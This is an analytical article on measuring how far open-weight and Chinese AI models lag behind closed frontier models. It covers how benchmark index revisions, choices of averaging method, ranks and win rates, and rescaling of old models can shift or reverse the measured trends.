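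Benchmarks from the period can give the trend a different starting point. SemiAnalysis, a firm that writes about chips and AI, averaged four benchmarks after scaling the era's best result to 100. On that average, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which came out more than two months after Claude 3 Opus. Matching DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o instead of Claude 3 Opus would cut Bulatov's widest lag from 9.8 months to about 7.5. A line from that point through the June figure would not reach zero until September 2027.

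The flat average has problems too. Its 18 measures are not independent evidence. One of them, which Dborin calls the coding index, combines several coding tests, and if those tests are also in the set, their results count more than once. Such overlap can easily happen, since the current and retired tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* include three versions of Terminal-Bench, two of FrontierCode and several forms of the same physics benchmark. Adding or removing near-duplicates changes the average lag even if no model has changed.

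Saturated tests can distort the average too. Suppose that closed models reach 98% on a test in January, open-weight models reach 98% in June, and nobody improves after that. If the lag is counted back to when closed models first reached that score, it is 5 months in June but 11 months in December, even though open-weight models caught up in June. Dborin does not explain how to treat such ties. Some of the moderate rises could therefore come from saturated tests, which would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

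The choice of tests matters as well as their number. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8–10 months on private benchmarks but only 4–6 on public ones. Haselhorst calls the Artificial Analysis index crude and prefers the ECI. Neither of Dborin's results is a neutral measure of the overall lag, but the 18 separate lags at least show that open models caught up mainly in coding.

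### What happened by 3 December

For a while the forecast looked accurate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. The report used data up to 1 September, when the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the closed leader on the index. Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's time horizons and got 4.4 months, so open models were still months behind on that measure when the gap on the index was small.

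The outcome is harder to judge because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in late October. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version (4.3) and 12 points behind on the new one. Between March and June, the closed frontier rose by about 3 points a month on an earlier version. At that pace, a 3-point gap is a lag of about one month, close to where a trend line reaching zero in December should have been.

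But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. Among models that people could download, the best score on the new version was 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot published the weights in early November, raising the best open-weight score to 46. Although the gap reported by the index had just quadrupled, PYMNTS, a news site about payments, wrote that week that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again. It cited a financial research benchmark on which Kimi had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

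Closed models then widened their lead to 18 points. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the index with 65 points, while Tom's Hardware put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. No other open-weight model was as close. The next best scored 33 in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a mid-November comparison of open-weight models.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, scored 57 on version 5, so closed models had passed Kimi's level at least three months before 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a similar figure for that date, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind earlier frontier scores and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 93-day lag is the one that matters for the frontier, and it is close to the 3.4 months that Bulatov had found in June.

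The forecast was therefore wrong, and probably not only because the index was rebuilt. Kimi was about a month behind on the old tests in late October, and it was still the leading open-weight model in early December. By Dborin's monthly method, its lag would have grown to about two months simply because time had passed. The lag would have fallen to zero only if an open-weight developer had matched the newest closed models, and none did.

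Votes on Arena, which do not depend on Artificial Analysis' tests, also show open models behind. IT之家 reports that in the last full week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1,527 points, while the best Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. With a 39-point gap, people would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. The gap looks much larger in months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, still had 1,503 points, so closed models had passed Kimi K3's level more than nine months earlier. Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Because nine months of new releases changed ratings so little, a small gap in points corresponds to a long lag.

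If Raschka's three months is the right comparison, Dborin's flat average of just under 5 months came closer to it than the line that fell to zero. But a proper test would need the same 18 measures, and Artificial Analysis has since moved many of its older tests, including GPQA Diamond, to a list of legacy evaluations. It has also switched its chart of open-weight and closed models to the Progress Index. Scores on that index can change after publication. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 341 points in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* on 20 November, but 337 in early December. Anyone who continues Dborin's trend on the index will have to recalculate the earlier lags too.

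## How can the rule for combining scores reverse a trend?

The index lag fell while the average of 18 lags stayed flat, largely because coding had more influence on the index. The rule for combining scores can even turn a rise into a fall when the scores themselves are unchanged and undisputed. This can happen when the set of tests in the average changes, or when an analyst uses another kind of mean, rescales the scores or replaces them with ranks.

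### Tests that join or leave

Suppose an index consists of one easy test, and a new model raises the best score on it from 80 to 90. At the same time, the index's owner adds a hard test, on which the new model scores 20. The index falls from 80 to 55, the average of 90 and 20, although nothing got worse. If the older model would have scored 5 on the hard test, the average of both tests rose from 42.5 to 55.

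This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses in the pooled data. In the next example, a model improves on both easy and hard tasks, but its users give it many more hard ones in the second year.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 66 of 100 |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 34 of 100 |

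Both reversals come from a change in weights. Hard tasks go from 20% to 80% of the total in the table, and the hard test goes from 0% to 50% of the index. In Simpson's paradox, every group has results in both years, so anyone with those results can recalculate the totals using a fixed mix of tasks. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the success rate rises from 45% to 55%. But a test newly added to an index may have no earlier results, which makes it impossible to tell whether performance on that test rose or fell.

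The pooled figure in the Simpson's paradox example also has a practical meaning, since users got only 34 of their 100 tasks done in the second year. By contrast, the fall from 80 to 55 happened only because the owner added a test.

Missing results can distort a comparison between two models in the same way. Suppose model X took only the easy test and scored 90, while model Y scored 95 on the easy test and 40 on the hard one. Averaging the available results puts X ahead, 90 to 67.5, even though Y did better on the only test both models took.

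*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary reasons for missing scores, including datasets that companies keep private and the cost of large benchmarks. Researchers usually drop the models or tests with missing scores, which can bias the result. Himmi and colleagues instead fill the gaps with ranks. If model A beats model B on a test that nobody ran on model C, then C could rank first, second or third. They treat the three positions as equally likely, so C has a one-in-three chance of beating A and a two-in-three chance of beating B. They then add these chances across all the tests.

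That seems fair if C's result is missing because the test was too expensive. But it overstates C's performance if the developer ran the test and withheld a bad score. Item response theory has a similar weakness.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. If a model's scores on two tests move from 45 and 45 to 90 and 10, the two means move in opposite directions:

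arithmetic: (45 + 45) / 2 = 45, then (90 + 10) / 2 = 50

geometric: √(45 × 45) = 45, then √(90 × 10) = 30

The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean when scores are uneven. Its best-known defence comes from research on computer speed. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that researchers should use it to summarise normalised results (results divided by those of a reference machine).

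In one of their examples, processor X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. Relative to X, Y's times are 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 2 and 0.5, so X also looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the choice of reference machine no longer matters.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith judges a computer by how long it takes to finish its work. With the weights that Fleming and Wallace gave the two programs, Y had the longest average time of three processors but the best geometric mean. Smith advised combining the times first and normalising afterwards. He also constructed an example where three kinds of mean rank three computers differently.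 Each program requires 100 million operations, and speeds are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on program 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Speed on program 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Total time, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |

Computer 1 has by far the best arithmetic mean but takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish. The harmonic mean ranks the computers correctly because, when the programs all have the same number of operations, it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time.

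The case for the geometric mean is weaker when the scores are percentages. Benchmark percentages already have a common range, so nobody has to divide them by a reference model's results. Scores of zero are also common on new benchmarks. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a recent evaluation that uses a geometric mean, notes that a single zero makes its index zero. Even when no score is zero, a rise from 1% to 2% on one test increases the geometric mean as much as a rise from 50% to 100%, though on a test of 100 questions the first rise could come from a single lucky answer.

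The geometric mean can also show opposite trends depending on whether an analyst counts successes or failures. In the example above, the geometric mean of the success rates falls, which looks like a decline. But the failure rates move from 55 and 55 to 10 and 90, so their geometric mean falls from 55 to 30, which looks like an improvement. The arithmetic mean leads to the same conclusion either way.

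Still, the geometric mean suits some purposes. If a job requires two steps that succeed independently, and a model's chances on them go from 45% each to 90% and 10%, its chance of finishing the job drops from about 20% to 9%. The model did get worse for that job. The arithmetic mean is the better guide for a user with separate tasks of each kind, who would get more done than before.

### How rescaling changes the weights

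An average can have equal weights on paper and very unequal ones in practice. Many analysts correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, so that random answers score 0 and perfect answers still score 100:

corrected score = 100 × (score − guessing rate) / (100 − guessing rate)

The division turns one raw point into 1 corrected point on a test with open answers, 1.33 on a four-option test and 2 on a two-option test. So in an equally weighted average of the three, the two-option test has 46% of the effective weight and the open-answer test has 23%.

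Correcting scores for guessing before averaging them can reverse a trend. Suppose scores fall from 50 to 44 on an open-ended test, where guessing earns about 0, and rise from 70 to 75 on a two-option test, where guessing earns about 50. The raw average falls from 60 to 59.5. The correction rescales the two-option scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. Those scores become 40 and 50, so the average rises from 45 to 47.

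Only the division matters here. Zhang and Hardt (2024) use the same algebra in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* when they replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. Each model's score becomes a × (old score) + (1 − a) × (guessing score), where *a* is the share of answers left unchanged. The second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order, while *a* acts as a weight on the test.

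Scaling each test's scores to the best model's score also changes the weights, and it lets one model affect the comparison between two others. In the next example, the best scores start at 40 on a hard test and 80 on an easy one. Then a new model scores 80 on both.

| | Hard test | Easy test | Scaled average before | Scaled average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30 | 60 | 75.0 | 56.3 |
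| Model Q | 20 | 75 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

Neither P nor Q has changed, but both averages fall and Q overtakes P. Fleming and Wallace described this problem, and their remedy, the geometric mean, works here even for percentages. Dividing by a new best score multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so P would stay ahead. An analyst who wants to keep the arithmetic mean can choose the reference scores once and leave them fixed. Without a fixed reference, the best score on every test is always 100, so the frontier on each test cannot appear to rise.

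A human reference avoids that problem, but the result then depends on which humans are chosen. On a hard four-option test, non-specialists might score 35 and specialists 65. If scores are rescaled so that guessing (25) becomes 0 and the human score becomes 100, a model that goes from 45 to 55 gains 100 points on the non-specialists' scale and 25 on the specialists'. The choice of people would change the test's weight in an average by a factor of four.

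### Ranks and win rates

Some researchers avoid the problem of scale by using only each test's ranking of the models, not the scores. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) looked for the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that disagrees with the separate rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding it can take impractically long, so they approximated it with the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks.

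They compared the Borda count with the arithmetic mean on three collections of language tests. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.92 on GLUE (105 models), 0.91 on SuperGLUE (24 models) and 0.82 on the multilingual XTREME (15 models). Both methods picked the same top model on each collection, but the model ranked third on XTREME by the mean was sixth by the Borda count. The method mattered far more when they ranked models on individual test items in nine other datasets. The mean and two versions of the Borda count picked three different winners in eight of the nine.

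Colombo and colleagues also reported that ranks were more robust than means when they simulated 20 tests and reversed the order of the models on some of them. The order from the mean was badly wrong after they had reversed as few as two tests, while their best rank-based method did not fail until they had reversed ten. But the simulation favours ranks, because neighbouring models were a full point apart on the reversed tests and often much closer on the others. If two neighbours are 0.1 points apart on each of the 18 other tests, those tests add 1.8 points to the difference in the right direction, and the two reversed tests add 2 points in the wrong direction. The mean then fails because of the difference in scale, which an analyst could have removed by rescaling.

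A related method is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, proves that the average win rate and the average rank always put models in the same order. Both depend on which other models are in the comparison. In this example, model A beats model B on three of five tests, and then someone adds model C.

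| | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 to 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Tests 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| A's win rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| B's win rate | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Adding C moves B ahead of A in the combined ranking, even though A and B keep the same order on every test. C beats A on two tests but never beats B, so including C helps B more than A.

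Win rates are also a poor measure of progress over time. Each comparison has one winner and one loser (or a tie that counts as half a win for each), so the average win rate of all the models is always 50%, however much they improve. A model's win rate can fall even when it improves on every test, because its rivals improved faster.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable in voting. If tests are the voters and models are the candidates, his theorem applies to any rule that uses only each test's ranking of three or more models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

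- The result is a consistent ranking, without circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.

Win rates break the last condition. Letting a majority of tests decide each pair of models satisfies it but can produce circles.

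The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they use more information than the rankings. If the scores are on a fixed scale, adding a model can't change the order of two others' averages. But Zhang and Hardt point out that averaging has its own problem, because someone has to decide how a point on one test compares with a point on another. The theorem also implies only that some possible set of rankings will cause trouble, not that every real set will.

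*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) checked how often adding one model to a real ranking reverses the order of two others. It used results on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and ranked the models by accuracy, speed and length of output. It found such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude, but not GPT-3.5, down a place for speed.

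They also found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for them. Across all the combinations of models and measures that they tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and was consistent 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. They identify conditions that guarantee a consistent ranking, for example that no two measures disagree on more than one pair of models. Arrow's theorem is therefore less of an obstacle when the tests largely agree, but the choice of tests also matters less in that case.

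### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much a ranking's stability depends on agreement among the tests behind it. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores across several tests and eleven that combine tests using win rates. They scored each benchmark's diversity from 0, if all its tests rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings look random. They then used an algorithm to search for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that average scores, the algorithm added random answers to some tests, which changes those tests' weights. For benchmarks that use win rates, it started with the top 20% of models and chose which weaker ones to add.

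More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. The search could reverse 54% of all pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tests and a diversity of 0.82, but only 12% on SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13.

These are worst cases. The algorithm could cut a test's influence to 1% of its normal level or less, which no sensible designer would do. But two designers could easily disagree about weights by a factor of two, and when the algorithm had to leave at least half of each test's answers unchanged, it could still reverse the order of 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model by 45% of the length of the table.

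A benchmark made of 100 copies of one test would be perfectly stable, so a low diversity score isn't good in itself. *Metritocracy* (2025) addresses how to choose a smaller group of tests that still represents the full set. One requirement is that if enough of the original tests place a model near the top, the smaller group must reflect this.

Win rates do better against cheating. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a test is enough to come first on it. On a set of 24 tests with 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tests under win rates but only 13 under the arithmetic mean. Win rates are thus the hardest rule to rig but also the most affected by the arrival of new models, so a designer has to decide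 which danger is greater.

### When the choice of average cannot matter

Some claims are safe from most of these problems. If an index has fixed tests and fixed weights, its change over time is:

change in index = sum(weight × change on each test)

If the score on every test rises and every weight is positive, the weighted average must rise too. The same is true of a weighted geometric mean, as long as no score is zero, and of any average of scores on fixed scales where higher is better. A model that is ahead on every test will also be ahead on all these averages.

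When one test score rises and another falls, whether the average rises depends on the weights. If a model's scores on two tests go from 45 and 45 to 90 and 10, the first rises by 45 points and the second falls by 35. The weighted arithmetic average then rises only if the first test has more than 35/80 of the weight, or about 44%. Someone who thinks the second test deserves 60% of the weight can reasonably say that the model got worse.

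The best score on every test can rise without raising the best average, because different models may lead on different tests. Suppose the leading model scores 60 on each of two tests. Two specialized models then come out, one scoring 70 and 20 and the other 20 and 70. The best score on each test rises from 60 to 70, but the best average stays at 60 because the new models each average 45.

If a follower's gap in points shrinks on every test, the gap between the two weighted averages also shrinks, provided each side's scores come from the same model throughout. This isn't guaranteed for time lags, which also depend on how fast scores on each test change.

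## What happens to a trend when an index replaces its tests?

In January 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 because version 4.0 replaced three of the index's ten tests with harder ones. The 23-point drop far exceeded the index's margin of error, which Artificial Analysis put at less than 1 point, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By early September the top score had climbed to 66, and within days two more versions lowered it to 53. These revisions are close to a natural experiment because the measure changes while the models stay the same.

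The table lists the main versions from Artificial Analysis' own history. The private share is the percentage of the total weight on private tests.

| Version | Date | Added or upgraded | Removed | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, 𝜏²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | None | Not stated |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (facts), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro (academic questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.5% plus CritPt's weight |
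| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 𝜏³-Banking | IFBench (following instructions), 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 18% |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New AI graders, corrected 𝜏³-Banking | None | 18% |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, harder CritPt, revised AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | 60% |

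Changing the graders affected scores much less than changing the tests did. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### The September re-ranking

Version 4.2 added two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and also changed the weights of existing ones. It moved 34% of the index's total weight, based on a comparison with the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1. The new tests received 25% between them, and the other 9% went to tests already in the index. GDPval-AA, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had led in June, dropped from 20% to 10%.

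Version 4.3 replaced tests with only 15% of the weight. The two versions together lowered some models' scores twice as much as others'.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | | 38 | 14 |

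Fable's 5-point lead over Astra disappeared, and Astra passed Opus 5. Among the lower-scoring models, the open-weight DeepSeek model led OpenAI's closed Luna by a point in August, when the programmer Simon Willison noted their scores, but trailed it by 2 points on version 4.3.

The lead of OpenAI's latest model, Astra, over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 4 points on version 4.2 to 6 points on version 4.3. The new Terminal-Bench accounts for almost 2 of those 6 points, because it has a weight of 10% and Artificial Analysis found Astra 19 percentage points ahead of Sol on it.

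### Reasons and timing

Artificial Analysis removed IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they had become saturated. It also wanted tasks closer to real work and more private tests, so that developers could not game the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These are good reasons, but replacing saturated tests with harder ones usually lowers the top score.

The timing of version 4.2 is more awkward because, by Artificial Analysis's own account, new models influenced it. The version came out on 4 September, the day after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Artificial Analysis said that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent launches, but that the index needed an immediate update because the frontier had moved so quickly in the preceding weeks.

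That doesn't mean it wanted to help OpenAI. It had been preparing parts of version 5 for months, and it says each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 is justified on its own merits. But an evaluator who already has the new models' scores can see which company a change will help, and may be influenced without intending it. Announcing the tests, weights and date before the models come out would remove most of this concern.

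### Why the open-weight gap widened in version 5

Version 5 widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, or to 26 without Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. Two models that were in the index both before and after the change show the same widening. Astra rose from 53 in September to 57 on version 5, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32. The distance between them went from at most 11 points to 25. (Patches in September also changed some judges and rating scales, so version 5 may not account for every point.)

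Component scores from Artificial Analysis help show where the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from. The best open-weight score on FrontierCode was 28%, so Kimi scored no more than that.

| Test | Private? | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to gap, index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
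| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | at most 28% | 15% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Other five tests | Mixed | | | 50% | about 1 or less |

Half of the index therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two models, and all four tests in that half were new or revised in version 5.

Privacy seems to explain only part of the 12 points. Haselhorst found longer lags on private benchmarks, but the two public tests at the top of the table contribute almost 7 of the points. Kimi was 31 percentage points behind on HLE-Diamond, even though it is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which developers had long been able to study. In September, GLM-5.3 had been only 6 percentage points behind Astra on the private AutomationBench-AA.

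Public tests can still be unfamiliar to developers. Anyone can now see the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, but the test was new, so developers had had little time to train on it. A large gap there fits the idea that open-weight developers tune their models to known tests.

The effect of difficulty is easiest to isolate on CritPt. If both models can solve all of the 30 easiest problems, leaving those problems out widens the gap between their scores by about 7 percentage points. CritPt has a weight of 10% in the index, so this adds only about 0.7 points to the index gap. HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode may also be harder than the tests they replaced, but they differ from those tests in other ways too.

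The two terminal tests give some evidence that the type of task matters. Both are public, have about 70 tasks and give credit only when every check passes. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but was 25 percentage points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The switch from general terminal work to scientific research probably explains part of this, although a difference in how new the tests are could too. The two coding tests suggest instead that it matters whether a test is public or private, since Kimi led on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 and was at least 18 percentage points behind on the private FrontierCode. But FrontierCode also assesses whether a maintainer would accept the code, which is a different standard from passing automated checks.

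The component scores show which tests widened the gap, but not how much privacy, difficulty and task type each contributed, because version 5 changed all three at once. To isolate the effect of privacy, an evaluator would need public and private tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Artificial Analysis now has something close to this for AA-Omniscience, because it calibrated a new public subset to give results consistent with the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public subset than on the private questions, its developer may have trained it on the public questions.

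### Rescoring old models

The most direct way to repair a broken trend is to run the old models on the new tests, so that every point uses the same measure, as in Bulatov's calculation of the open-weight lag. This was easy for version 4.1.1, when Artificial Analysis updated all its published results. For version 5, it rescored only the newest models, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. Globaia's chart went back to 2023, so the site switched it from the Intelligence Index to the ECI.

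Rescoring is expensive, and it is impossible once a provider withdraws a closed model. Even recent models can be inaccessible. When version 4.1 came out in June 2026, the first-place model, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable.

Old models can also be too weak for the new tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the best score on CritPt was 11.6% when it joined the index, and that several models solved no problems. Such floor effects can also change the shape of a trend. The next table applies Epoch's formula to a hypothetical series of models whose capability rises by 10 points a year. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, but the old test has a difficulty of 110 and the new one 160.

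| Year | Capability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 120 | 73% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 130 | 88% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 140 | 95% | 12% |
| 5 | 150 | 98% | 27% |
| 6 | 160 | 99% | 50% |

Progress appears to slow on the old test and speed up on the new one, even though capability rises steadily. Early scores on the new test are very noisy. If it had 70 tasks, the first two models would differ by less than one solved task on average.

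### Linking versions through shared models

Chain-linking avoids running old models again. Statisticians use it when the basket of goods in a price index changes. An analyst finds a model with scores on both versions of an AI index and uses it to convert new scores to the old scale:

linked score = new score × (shared model's old score / shared model's new score)

Suppose a new model scores 60 on version 4.3. Converting that score to version 4.1.1 using Astra's scores on both versions gives 60 × 61 / 53 = 69. Using Fable 5.1's scores gives 75, and using DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's gives 88. Adding the difference between each model's two scores, instead of multiplying by their ratio, gives 68, 73 and 77.

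Using many shared models would make the conversion steadier but couldn't remove the disagreement. Astra and Fable both score 53 on version 4.3, so no rule that converts 53 to a single number can recover both 61 and 66. Chain-linking works well only when a revision changes similar models' scores by similar amounts, as version 4.1.1 mostly did.

Errors also build up along the chain. Going from version 4.0 to version 5 through each main version takes four links. If each link is off by about 2 points in a random direction, the typical total error is about 4 points. If all the errors are in the same direction, for instance because the analyst always links through leading closed models that do unusually well on new tests, the total is about 8 points.

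### Estimating one continuous scale

The ECI and the Progress Index use item response theory, which in effect fits all the links at once, so a low score on a hard new test doesn't necessarily lower a model's estimated capability. Epoch AI keeps old tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) in the fit because they connect early models to later ones.

In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how Epoch would re-base the scale. The rough plan was to keep the two anchor models at their fixed values as new tests arrive. Epoch had initially left out models from before 2023 because it had few results for them and feared that noisy estimates would mislead people. The method therefore still needs enough informative scores for old models.

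Epoch AI warns that refitting the scale also changes earlier scores. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. By September, Epoch AI listed them as 161.7 and 162.5. New results for the two models may have caused some of the rise, but the gap between their scores hardly changed.

GPT-4's score moved further. Epoch had it at 125.8 in a table from mid-2026, while Globaia's later chart of Epoch's data shows it at 122. New benchmarks, new results or a change in the fitting method could each explain the change. With the frontier now at 174, the rise since GPT-4 is 52 points using the later value and 48 using the earlier one. The difference equals about three months of progress at Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year. Anyone studying a trend should therefore check whether the conclusion also holds in an older edition of the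 index.

A single scale works poorly when new tests require different skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. The same problem can arise among AI models. Kimi beat Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and lost heavily on Terminal-Bench-Science, but on a single scale the more capable model should have the higher expected score on both. A single-scale formula has to treat such a reversal as noise, even if it reflects a real difference in skills.

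### METR's revisions

METR revised its time horizon estimates twice in early 2026. In January, it moved to a new version of its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and published new estimates. In March, it corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Before the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, called this the largest single jump in the record and raised its probability of an "accelerating" scenario from 76% to 78%. It had earlier projected 10.7 hours for that month, based on a doubling time of 89 days. The later figure for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, which is 1.3 hours above the projection instead of 3.8.

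The correction mattered much less for the long-run trend. In January, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, and Globaia's chart, with data to April, shows 129. At that pace, the difference between 14.5 and 12 hours equals about five weeks of progress.

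## Are open-weight and Chinese models catching up?

In October, a change of tests quadrupled the open-weight gap on the Artificial Analysis index, so no single index can settle whether open-weight and Chinese models are catching up. Other measures also disagree sharply. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" by March 2026. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about 8 months behind the frontier.

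The size of the US lead over China matters for policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that US companies can slow AI development only by as much as that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

The table lists the main estimates.

| Who is behind | Measure | Period | Method | Lag or gap | Direction |
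|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over the period | 3 months, 7 points | Not given |
| Open-weight | ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | Daily comparison with the frontier | 4 months, 8 points | Slightly longer |
| Open-weight | 8 private benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | Threshold crossings | 8–10 months | Growing since early 2025 |
| Open-weight | 9 public benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | Threshold crossings | 4–6 months | Growing since early 2025 |
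| Open-weight | WeirdML | To August 2025 | Time to match OpenAI's o1 models | At least 11 months | Not shrinking |
| Open-weight | METR's time horizons (Mozilla) | To September 2026 | Fit to METR's data | 4.4 months | Not given |
| Open-weight | Four agentic benchmarks (SemiAnalysis) | November 2025 to June 2026 | Time to match the first leading closed models | 4.8–6 months | Shorter than in earlier eras |
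| Open-weight | Arena (Stanford HAI) | March 2026 | Difference in ratings | 49 points | Up from 7 in August 2024 |
| Chinese | Arena (Stanford HAI) | March 2026 | Difference in ratings | 39 points | Up from 5 in February 2025 |
| Chinese | ECI (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | Average over the period | 7 months (range 4–14) | Not given |
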